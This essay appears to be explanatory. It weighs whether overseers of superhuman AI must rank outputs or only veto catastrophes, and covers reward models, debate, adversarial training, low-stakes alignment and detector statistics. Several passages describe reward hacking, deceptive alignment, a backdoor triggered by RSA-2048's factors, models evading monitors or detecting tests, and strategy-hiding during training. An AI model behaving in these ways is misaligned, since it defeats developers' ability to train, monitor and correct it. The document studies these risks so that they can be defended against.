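# Judging full output quality or catching only egregious failures: what evaluators of superhuman AI must be able to do

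## The two standards and the background they need

Developers train AI systems partly on judgements of their outputs. An evaluator, meaning a person or a person assisted by AI, judges each output, and training shifts the system towards outputs that are judged better. This works as long as the evaluator can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder when the system's work surpasses anything a person could produce. Researchers disagree about how much the evaluator must still be able to do then. Under one standard, the evaluator must be able to judge full quality, including which of two good outputs is better. Under the other, the evaluator need only recognise an egregious failure, meaning an output or action that is clearly harmful or false and that the evaluator would never accept.

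Suppose a bank commissions software to move money between its customers' accounts, and an AI system writes it better than any engineer could. The system offers two sound designs. One locks both accounts during each transfer. The other adds every transfer to a permanent log and calculates balances from the log. To rank the designs, reviewers must judge which serves the bank better. That may depend on how traffic grows over ten years, or on what happens when the power fails halfway through a transfer, and the bank's own staff may be worse at weighing such things than the system is. A veto is a yes-or-no judgement that an output is unacceptable. Reviewers can exercise one without comparing the designs, but they must be able to spot code that skims a fraction of a cent from each transfer into an outside account, or that loses a payment when two arrive at the same moment.

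A veto is meant to block only egregious failures, so software that runs slowly or prints an ugly statement is still acceptable. Reviewers can make two kinds of error: a miss lets unacceptable code through, and a false alarm blocks acceptable code. They can easily spot theft when a line sends money to a stranger, but they may miss a rounding rule that loses money only under rare timing.

### How judgements train a model

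Evaluators become involved fairly late in developing an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage of training, pretraining, in which developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and gives the model broad knowledge, without anyone grading its answers. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward to encourage desirable outputs and discourage the rest.

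The reward can come from a measurement or from people. A program can often check results in mathematics and code, and the score it produces is an outcome reward. The bank's software, for example, might receive one for passing a set of tests. When no test captures what people want, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Asking a person for every single reward would cost far too much, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network to predict what people would say. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair they marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The network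 assigns a reward to every moment of a clip and adds the rewards up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The trained network is a reward model, which scores outputs in the evaluator's place while the agent learns to earn higher scores. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The evaluators only had to recognise a better attempt, and nobody had to steer the robot through the movement or write a formula for it.

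Under the formula, adding ten points to both totals doesn't change the predicted preference, so comparisons determine the gaps between scores but not their overall level, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank outputs, but it doesn't define a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Someone has to set that threshold separately before the model can be used as a veto.

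Researchers soon applied the same method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, then trained a reward model to predict which outputs their labellers would prefer, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed explicit instructions more reliably than GPT-3 and gave answers that the labellers found more appropriate.

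### When the system outperforms its evaluators

Preference learning can train a system to outperform the people who judge it, because evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that this is true for many tasks. It also lists outcomes that people cannot evaluate unaided, such as raw machine code, a folded protein, or the release of a gene into an ecosystem, where the effects arrive late.

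Such cases are a problem because a reward model learns what evaluators approve of. As long as evaluators understand the work, their approval follows quality reasonably closely. Once they don't, it depends on whatever else they use to judge the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, cites a documented bias of reward models towards longer answers. Raters who are tired or out of their depth may treat length as a sign of quality, and training then amplifies the habit. Similarly, if reviewers at the bank like generous, reassuring comments in the code, training would produce more comments without improving the software.

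Training also leads an agent to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a fresh agent against it. The score from the reward model climbed while the real game score plummeted. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a loophole in how the reward is determined. The researchers could detect it because anyone can check the true score in an Atari game. Payment software beyond any engineer's understanding may have no true score to check. Strangeness is not a reliable sign of a loophole either. An evaluator who penalised everything baffling would have penalised Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played when no human would have recommended it, and which turned the game in the program's favour.

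Work that is difficult in this way may still be within human understanding. The forum essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* centres on an AI that takes many actions. A person could understand any one of them after long investigation, but investigating them all would take too much labour. What evaluators miss then depends on how much labour the developer spends on each action. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers could verify, but only at a prohibitive cost per judgement.

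Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, participants who answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The experimenters could tell who was right because specialists could answer the questions, but supervisors of a superhuman system would not have that check.

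DeepMind's version of the aim, amplified oversight, is for a person's feedback on an output to be as good as it would be if they understood all the reasons the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Shah and colleagues plan to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. For the long contract, the critic would direct the judge to a few faulty lines; for the bank, it might quote the rounding rule and show a sequence of transfers that makes money disappear. The judge would then only have to confirm the flaw rather than find it. This depends on an honest debater being able to rebut bad-faith arguments efficiently, which Shah and colleagues treat as an open research problem.

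### Three positions

One camp holds that evaluators must match the system's level. An early and influential version of this view is the recursive reward modelling of Leike and colleagues. People train a first agent on work they can judge unaided, use it to help them judge a more capable agent, and repeat the process with each new agent. For an agent that writes novels, the helpers might summarise the plot and check the prose; for payment software, they might trace every route by which money can leave an account. The scheme needs each helper's task to be simpler than the task under evaluation, and Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors grow from one round to the next. Shah and colleagues, a current example of this camp, see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human ability, so they do not rely on unaided humans to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Both groups require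 the evaluator's understanding of the work to keep up with the system, but neither insists that the final verdict be a ranking. Leike and colleagues, for example, assume a yes-or-no verdict for simplicity when they compare their scheme with problems in complexity theory.

Others think a reliable veto is enough for safety. They hold that ability can come from pretraining and outcome rewards, so the evaluator only has to catch the theft and the lost payment. Paul Christiano formalized the idea in *learning with catastrophes*, which pairs an ordinary reward with an oracle that marks catastrophic episodes. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the researcher Daniel Ziegler argues for concentrating on the worst actions because a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause irrecoverable harm in a small number of them.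 Research on AI control, which plans for a model that may be working against its developers, bases its safety argument on something close to a veto. If the model produced an output that would cause harm, the overseers would notice and step in before the harm occurred. Shah and colleagues include control in their strategy, but as a second line of defence behind a well-trained model. They do not make the stronger claim that the veto is enough without good judgement in training.

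The remaining position is that a trainer cannot separate the two. On this view, outcome rewards teach a model whatever raises the measured outcome, which can include ways of getting past the people who hold the veto. A system rewarded when a bank's books balance might learn to make them appear to balance. A reply in the forum discussion *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* comes close to making this argument. The original post had proposed keeping AI to tasks that people feel they can competently judge. The commenter objects to a world in which developers keep training smarter systems but can fine-tune them only on feedback signals from the outside world. Such systems would get steadily better at predicting and manipulating whatever can be observed, and the commenter expects catastrophe from reward hacking or from deceptive alignment, in which a model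 behaves well under training while pursuing something else. The commenter would rather stop building systems that capable. Move 37 also gives the position some support, because an evaluator who cannot tell a brilliant solution from an exploit may not know what to veto. Leike and colleagues raise that difficulty but list "unacceptable outcomes" as a separate challenge from reward hacking. In their examples, such as a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients, the outcome is easy to judge, and the hard part is making sure that the robot never has to try it in order to learn.

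### To train, to block, to release

A developer can use an evaluator's judgement to train the model, to block a single action, or to decide whether to release the system. Arguments about what evaluators can do often conflate these uses, and one review may serve several of them. A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes an AI that submits a bug fix for review; the reviewer has to rate how good the change is and also determine whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it adds a security hole. The developer could use the rating in training and block the change if the reviewer finds it harmful.

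In training, a judgement changes the model, so an error affects more than the output being judged. If a reviewer approves the hidden rounding rule, reinforcement makes the model slightly more likely to write other hidden rounding rules.

Blocking stops one output and leaves the model unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places filters that detect and block harmful content after training, when developers build the model into a usable product. The evaluator has to judge an action before it takes effect, and something has to happen in place of a blocked action. Shah and colleagues discuss shutting the system down, sending the case to a more detailed audit, and substituting an action from a more trusted system. Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. If a car's command to steer towards a wall is blocked, the car still needs a safe command to replace it, and a bank that halts its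 payment software stops its customers' payments.

A release decision covers the whole system, including outputs nobody has seen yet, but the evidence for it consists of sampled outputs and deliberate attempts to provoke failure. In a control evaluation, for example, testers prompt or retrain the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and see how far it gets against the safeguards. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* suggests that developers deploy a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI assistance.

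The uses also interfere with one another. Shah and colleagues point out that when training against a judge makes bad behaviour disappear, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. Their general rule is to check a finished model with different techniques from those used to train it, and they caution against using a monitor as a training signal. They see little harm in using the same techniques for monitoring and for checks before release. Developers who compare several versions of a model and keep the one that sets off the monitor least often may still pick the one that hides its behaviour best, but Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor in practice.

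## The proposal to combine an average reward with a test for catastrophe

Paul Christiano's 2016 proposal, learning with catastrophes, uses a reward to score an agent's ordinary work and a separate oracle to identify catastrophes. By a catastrophe he means something people would not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

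### Reward, oracle and search

The agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. For the bank's payment software, an episode might be one day of business, and the reward might be the share of payments that arrived on time. The oracle reads a transcript and labels it catastrophic or not. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality analyst at the company.

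Christiano wants the oracle to mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. He needs both requirements because he assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does to them. If the oracle looked only at outcomes, a sufficiently hostile environment could produce a disaster regardless of what the agent did, and no policy would pass. Judging decisions avoids this problem but makes the oracle's job harder. The analyst must work out whether the software could have known that a transfer would go wrong, not just whether the money was lost.

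The oracle is available only during training. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is at work, nobody has time to review each action, and the oracle does not block any of them. One catastrophic transcript in a real episode then counts as outright failure. Christiano measures success by two numbers, the probability of such a failure and the total reward if none occurs. The agent should earn about as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

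A developer with unlimited use of the oracle could "harden" any ordinary learning algorithm. Before each episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment and shows the oracle the transcripts. If a transcript is catastrophic, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, which is lower than any real episode can earn, and begins the search again. The real episode starts only when the search finds no catastrophe. This process ends for a competent learner, because the number of corrections cannot exceed the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

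The procedure is impracticable because the search would take too long. An environment can present something different at every step, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If ten things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years.

Christiano's practical substitute is an adversary, a second agent that plays the environment and earns reward by leading the first agent into catastrophe. The two play a number of games before each real episode, in the hope that a situation the adversary cannot produce will not arise in reality either. Christiano does not think this can work on its own. He imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. But the real world is complex enough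 to produce failures that the adversary had no time to find.

An adversary may also be unable to construct a situation in which the model would misbehave. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Christiano. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to write that input, but someone might publish the factors after the model's release. Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing it, and to have an overseer judge how the model would behave in it. Hubinger also weights each situation by its probability. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, and the model would misbehave in it half the time, it contributes a risk of 1 in 2,000.

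*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a newer approach. The plan is to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing even one example of such a failure, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC has an efficient estimator for simple networks, but its accuracy is averaged over random weights. Training introduces structure that can make such an estimator badly wrong, and the researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of this.

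### What counts as acceptable

Someone has to decide what counts as "acceptable" behaviour before any of these searches can start. Hubinger quotes two conditions from Christiano that the definition should meet. The first is that people should be able to be happy with a model that "always behaves acceptably, and achieves a high reward on average". The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour at all times "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

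These conditions are in tension. If the bank accepted only the best possible design, acceptable software would be safe, but meeting the standard would be as hard as the job itself. Every model could meet the standard if the bank accepted any code that runs, but then it would also accept code that steals. Hubinger sets the standard well below good performance, allowing honest mistakes and output that does nothing interesting. A model that answered every request with an empty file would always meet this standard, so the incentive to write useful software has to come entirely from the reward.

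There is reason to expect that some standard can meet both conditions. Good performance is a narrow and complicated target, whereas a great many models never choose actions designed to break the training process, and training can go on improving performance among those models. Developers may still want a test that requires more than avoiding catastrophe, so that a model drifting towards deception fails before it becomes good at deceiving. However, a stricter test also rules out more models that are harmless and capable.

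Hubinger's candidates for acceptability include non-deception and corrigibility, meaning that the model lets people correct it. Both are properties of a model, and a single output may not reveal them. Reviewers at the bank can check that a piece of code does not steal, but they cannot tell from the code whether the model that wrote it is honest. Certifying honesty is therefore a considerably larger job than vetoing bad code.

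Christiano later narrowed what the test must exclude to malign failures, in which a system remains competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it as they would an ordinary security flaw. For example, a model that writes payment software fails benignly if it overlooks a rare coincidence of timing that causes a payment to be lost, and malignly if it deliberately hides a rule that sends the money elsewhere.

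Reviewers would want to veto both malign and benign failures. Christiano concentrates on malign ones and doubts that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is possible or necessary, though he accepts that they can be disastrous when a lot is at stake, as human incompetence can. His approach therefore covers less than a veto on all egregious failures would. Even the speeding car in his original example would be a benign failure if the system had only misread the road.

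The boundary between innocent error and malice can also blur. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A powerful search will exploit even a small, innocent error in the prediction, and the result may resemble malice. Christiano hopes to keep the two categories apart by aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

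### Good on average, acceptable always

A simpler approach is to give unacceptable outputs a low reward and train as usual. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but its guarantee holds only on average, and only while the model's tasks resemble those it was trained on.

Even if nothing changes after training, an average is weak protection. Hubinger considers a model that behaved acceptably at all n steps of training, where each step is independent and every possible rate of failure seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one unacceptable act during m steps of deployment is then

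m / (n + m + 1).

After a million steps without an unacceptable act, the risk of one is about 1 per cent over 10,000 steps of deployment and about 50 per cent over another million. The outlook improves considerably if the model's users can survive a few such acts.

Small risks accumulate because the agent has to get through every step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 paper on agents that can consult a mentor, expresses the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as a product,

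μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μ_t is the chance of getting safely through step t if nothing has gone wrong before it. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. Learning theorists usually measure an algorithm by its regret, which is how far it falls short of a good policy in total. They are normally content if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the average shortfall then fades away. With irreparable mistakes, the total itself has to shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps increases.

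Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, any algorithm either constantly asks its mentor what to do or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also prove that if an algorithm could learn the mentor's kind of policy in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, then it can learn safely with the mentor's help. Its regret and its rate of questions both approach zero over time.

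The hopeful result supports the general idea of protecting a learner with expert judgement, but the mentor does more than Christiano's oracle. The agent can ask for help while it works, and the mentor answers with an action. The mentor must therefore know a safe action, whereas the oracle only needs to recognise a catastrophe.

### A judge more competent than the system

Recognising a catastrophe may itself be hard. Christiano accepts a human oracle only for weak AI systems, because a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. For powerful systems, he wants a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. The team also needs an adequate solution to informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough of the system's own knowledge to judge what it did. In his later work on worst-case guarantees, he again considers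 success much more likely when the overseer is significantly smarter than the model. He suspects that safety researchers have been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model significantly smarter than its overseer.

This concession removes much of the veto's appeal, which was that the bank's reviewers could stop theft without understanding the two designs as well as the system does. Now they need helpers who understand the code better than its author does, and such helpers could probably also give useful advice on which design to choose. Learning with catastrophes therefore gives little support to the view that evaluators can fall behind the system and still keep it safe.

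Part of the separation still holds. A developer can average the reward over many episodes, so its random errors tend to cancel out. But a single wrong verdict from the oracle can be catastrophic, and training against the oracle makes its misses matter more. The reward can also come from a source other than the expert team, such as a count of on-time payments, if that measures the software's everyday performance well enough. Some rankings depend on facts that skill in reading code doesn't provide, such as whether the bank plans to expand abroad, and a judge who is excellent at finding theft may have no particular authority on those facts.

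Christiano may also be asking for more competence than reviewers need to veto an output. Reviewers do not have to be better programmers than the system if a critic helps them, as in debate, although the critic must still be able to find the flaw.

The judge would still be necessary even with better ways of searching for catastrophes. ARC's plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs or their results, and the ARC researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

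### When no single act matters

In 2021 Christiano described the opposite case, which he calls low-stakes alignment. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. For this to hold, AI systems must be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources quickly. If they start to behave badly, developers must have time to collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

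His formal goal is for the total value of the system's decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

O(ρk√T).

T is the number of decisions. ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can matter, measured by comparing the expected value of different outputs at a given step, assuming that the system is aligned at every later step. k is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the system on what has happened. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor.

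Suppose that a bad decision costs the bank at most $10, that retraining lags 100 decisions behind, and that the constant factor is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound allows a loss of $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it allows $10 million, so the average falls to 10 cents per decision even though the total grows. But if one decision could cost the bank $1 billion, the bound over a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too large to reassure the bank.

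Christiano derives the bound by considering each decision separately. Because ρ assumes good behaviour after each decision, the total loss is the sum, over all steps, of the difference in value between an aligned output and the actual one. Continued training on new data can keep this sum to the order of √T. This is proven when the training loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that following the slope downhill leads to the best solution. A neural network's loss is not convex, so for that case Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that he considers consistent with experiments. He also assumes at first that the developer can calculate the true value of every output, but then admits that the evidence for some decisions will take years to arrive.

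A veto on single acts does little in this setting, since by assumption no single act does much damage. Suppose the software decides the order in which to process payments and slightly favours some customers thousands of times a day, costing someone a cent each time. Reviewers would have no reason to block any one of these choices, and trying to do so would mostly raise false alarms. The result is diffuse harm, which arises from many outputs together although none is an egregious failure. Christiano thinks such situations can be very dangerous. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, the world could gradually deteriorate as long as people did not understand the steps.

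Retraining helps only if the reward reflects those small differences, so the reward must be a quality signal. Requiring a model to earn a high average reward therefore relies on the strong assumption that the reward measures what people want, and a test for catastrophe cannot correct the reward when it doesn't. If evaluators only veto catastrophes, such a reward has to come from somewhere else. This may be feasible for software judged by whether it passes tests, but it is less obvious for decisions whose effects are slow or disputed.

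*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes definition to a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. Much of its hypothetical argument depends on engineering that keeps the stakes low. One copy of the system advises the developers but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Debate training limits the proportion of bad outputs, and further training during deployment keeps that proportion within the limit.

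Containment serves much of the purpose of a veto here, but people still have to reward correct answers reliably enough, on tasks that would take a human researcher 5 to 15 days. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased on the remaining questions. They also need evidence that the model is not avoiding successful strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced. Nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence. They do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument for safety on this basis.

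### Tolerable or optimal

People face a similar choice outside AI between avoiding disaster and pursuing the best result. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's models, discusses it in her essay *When robustly tolerable beats precariously optimal*. An arrangement that stays tolerable whatever happens can be better than one that is ideal when all goes well and ruinous otherwise.

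Askell applied the same thinking to AI in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). With more powerful models, she mainly wants things to go well enough that people can keep improving them. She argues that many perfect systems are brittle, and although she would like to reach the ceiling, she cares much more about raising the floor.

How much failure to tolerate depends on how much harm it does. Askell thinks that a person who never fails may be attempting too little, but she would not urge someone with a family and no savings to found a start-up. She is happy to revise a model's instructions repeatedly, because the failures are small and she can fix them. She thinks people tend to underestimate how bad unrecoverable failures are, and that the right rate for very harmful ones is close to zero. This fits Christiano's division well, since retraining can correct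 small errors only as long as no large error makes further retraining impossible.

This is a good argument for putting the veto first, but it assumes that people can tell what counts as a catastrophe. Anyone would recognise the disaster in Askell's everyday examples, such as losing a house or injuring one's hands. She doesn't conclude that developers should give up ranking. In the character training she describes in the same interview, the model produces responses to a query and then ranks them by how well they fit the traits she has written for it.

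## How much a ranking and a veto each tell the trainer

A trainer learns from rankings which outputs are better, but not whether any of them is good enough. If evaluators only veto outputs, the trainer learns which ones to rule out but nothing about how the rest differ.

### Scores without a zero point

The formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of video clips is the Bradley–Terry model. One way to derive it is to assume that evaluators judge with some random error. Each output x has a true score r(x), and the evaluator perceives that score plus an error. If the errors are independent and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the evaluator prefers output a to output b follows the same formula, with r(a) and r(b) in place of the two clips' totals. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives

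P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a constant added to every score changes nothing, and the overall level stays open.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't show whether any output is good enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons, the estimated scores approach the true ones, but only up to an added constant. Statisticians can fix the constant by convention, such as making the scores sum to zero, but zero then marks the average of the outputs in the set, which may all be terrible. The constant can also differ from task to task, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, because evaluators only compare outputs for the same task. A bank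 that found a sensible cut-off for its payment code could not assume that it also works for its fraud reports.

This causes trouble when a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If all of them are bad, the developer keeps the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable outputs chosen this way more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting evaluators reject every candidate. The option to reject gets its own score, which the trainer subtracts from all the others, so a positive score means that evaluators would usually prefer the output to nothing. In a small test on film reviews, this reduced unacceptable choices by 70 per cent.

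The remedy sets the threshold on the quality scale, so it works only if harm lowers the score. Code that skims a fraction of a cent from each transfer may be otherwise excellent, and reviewers who miss the theft will give it a high score.

A veto has the opposite weakness, since an empty file always passes. If the trainer gives 0 to acceptable outputs and −1 to the rest, an empty file and an excellent payment system both get 0, so the reward doesn't push the model from one towards the other. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the trainer samples a group of answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer passes, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With 32 answers per group and one veto in 10,000 outputs, every answer passes in about 997 groups out of 1,000.

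### Bits per label

Information theory provides a common unit for the two kinds of judgement. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If "yes" has probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. When an evaluator who never errs vetoes 1 output in 10,000, each label carries about 0.0015 bits. The rare veto is very informative, at about 13 bits, but the other 9,999 labels only confirm what the trainer expected.

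If either output is equally likely to be the better one, an error-free comparison carries one bit. If the evaluator picks the worse output 27 per cent of the time, the comparison carries 1 − H(0.27), or about 0.16 bits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators err this often when the better output scores one point higher. Even at that error rate, the comparison carries about 100 times as much information as the veto label.

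This advantage nearly disappears when the outputs are almost equal. If one output is better by a tenth of a point, the evaluator is right only 52.5 per cent of the time, and the comparison provides about 0.0018 bits, hardly more than the veto. The value of ranking strong outputs therefore depends heavily on how often people misjudge them. Errors reduce the value of vetoes too. An evaluator who catches 95 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones provides only about 0.0006 bits per label at the same failure rate.

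The veto's low figure also depends on which outputs the evaluator sees. If an adversary like Christiano's finds a batch in which half the outputs are bad, an error-free verdict on each output provides one bit of information. The developer can learn much more per label this way, but the batch no longer shows how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Bits measure how much uncertainty a label removes, but a trainer may care much more about some uncertainties than others. Suppose that choosing the better of two designs is worth $100 to the bank on average, while 1 output in 10,000 contains a theft that would cost it $10 million. Perfect ranking gains $100 per decision, and a perfect veto saves an average of $1,000 per output, despite carrying far fewer bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates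 that reinforcement learning on long tasks may give a model about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining does, but he grants that the value of information depends on what it is about. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely matters.

A small amount of information can also change a model considerably. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained a language model on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt supplied at most one bit, so the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Adjusting about 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion of the model's own. If one output in 10,000 were vetoed, 320,000 error-free veto labels would carry only about 470 bits.

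The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which it labels speculative. Pretraining supplies a lot of information, but most of it is about predicting the next word, while every bit of a success-or-failure reward is about the task itself. This assumes the reward is correct. If reviewers miss the hidden rounding rule, the few bits they supply are about which code passes review rather than which code is correct.

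### Estimating a rare failure

Before releasing its payment software, the bank wants to know how often the software fails, and it learns this slowly from clean results. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, the bank needs enough clean samples to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956 (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). The number needed is about 3 divided by p, so for a rate of one in a billion, the bank would need about three billion clean samples.

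These figures assume that the evaluator recognises every failure. An evaluator who catches 95 per cent of them needs about 31,500 samples, and one who catches half needs about 60,000. If the evaluator always misses a particular kind of failure, no number of samples will reveal it.

The samples must also be independent. Suppose the bank writes 1,200 test prompts and makes 25 variations of each. If results within each set of variations have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's rough correction reduces the 30,000 samples to the equivalent of about 8,800, and the bank can rule out only failure rates above about 3.4 in 10,000. If customers use the software in ways that the tests don't represent, a clean result puts no limit on how often it fails for them.

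The worse a missed failure would be, the more evidence a developer needs. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. The regulator starts out thinking that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate of 1 in 20,000 are equally likely. Release would be justified only if the model produced 92,097 samples in a row without a failure.

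Skilled attackers can provide the evidence more efficiently. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. For a model suspected of failing once in 1,000, one failed campaign provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts. The percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them, for instance by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe. That measurement will be too optimistic if the model being tested detects the test and behaves better.

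When harmful outputs are rare, a detector can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the software writes a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and an automatic detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It catches 95 harmful outputs but raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged outputs is harmful. The detector is still useful, because people have about 10,000 outputs to examine instead of a million. But a developer who blocked every flagged output would discard about 105 acceptable outputs for each harmful one stopped.

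### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

A developer can reduce misses by adding detectors and blocking an output if any of them objects. If their errors are independent and each misses 5 per cent of harmful outputs, two of them together miss 0.25 per cent and three miss 0.0125 per cent. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of harmful outputs fool every detector. If each detector independently misses a fraction q of the remainder, k detectors together miss a fraction

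s + (1 − s)qᵏ,

where s is the shared blind spot, here 0.01. More detectors shrink the second term, but they never bring the total below s. The table applies both assumptions to the million outputs above. Each detector misses 5 per cent overall in both cases, and false alarms are independent.

| Detectors | Harmful outputs missed, independent errors | Harmful outputs missed, 1% shared blind spot | False alarms |
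|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 19,898 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 1.01 | 29,698 |

If the detectors share a blind spot, the third adds almost 10,000 false alarms and prevents hardly any misses. The developer could instead block an output only if two detectors both flag it. If their errors are independent, this reduces false alarms to about 100 but raises misses to about 10.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a method with language models in which several copies of a checker vote on an output and the generator tries again until enough approve. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the model gave in or otherwise erred 62 per cent of the time. When at least four of six checkers had to approve, the error rate fell to 15.6 per cent, at 6.6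 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

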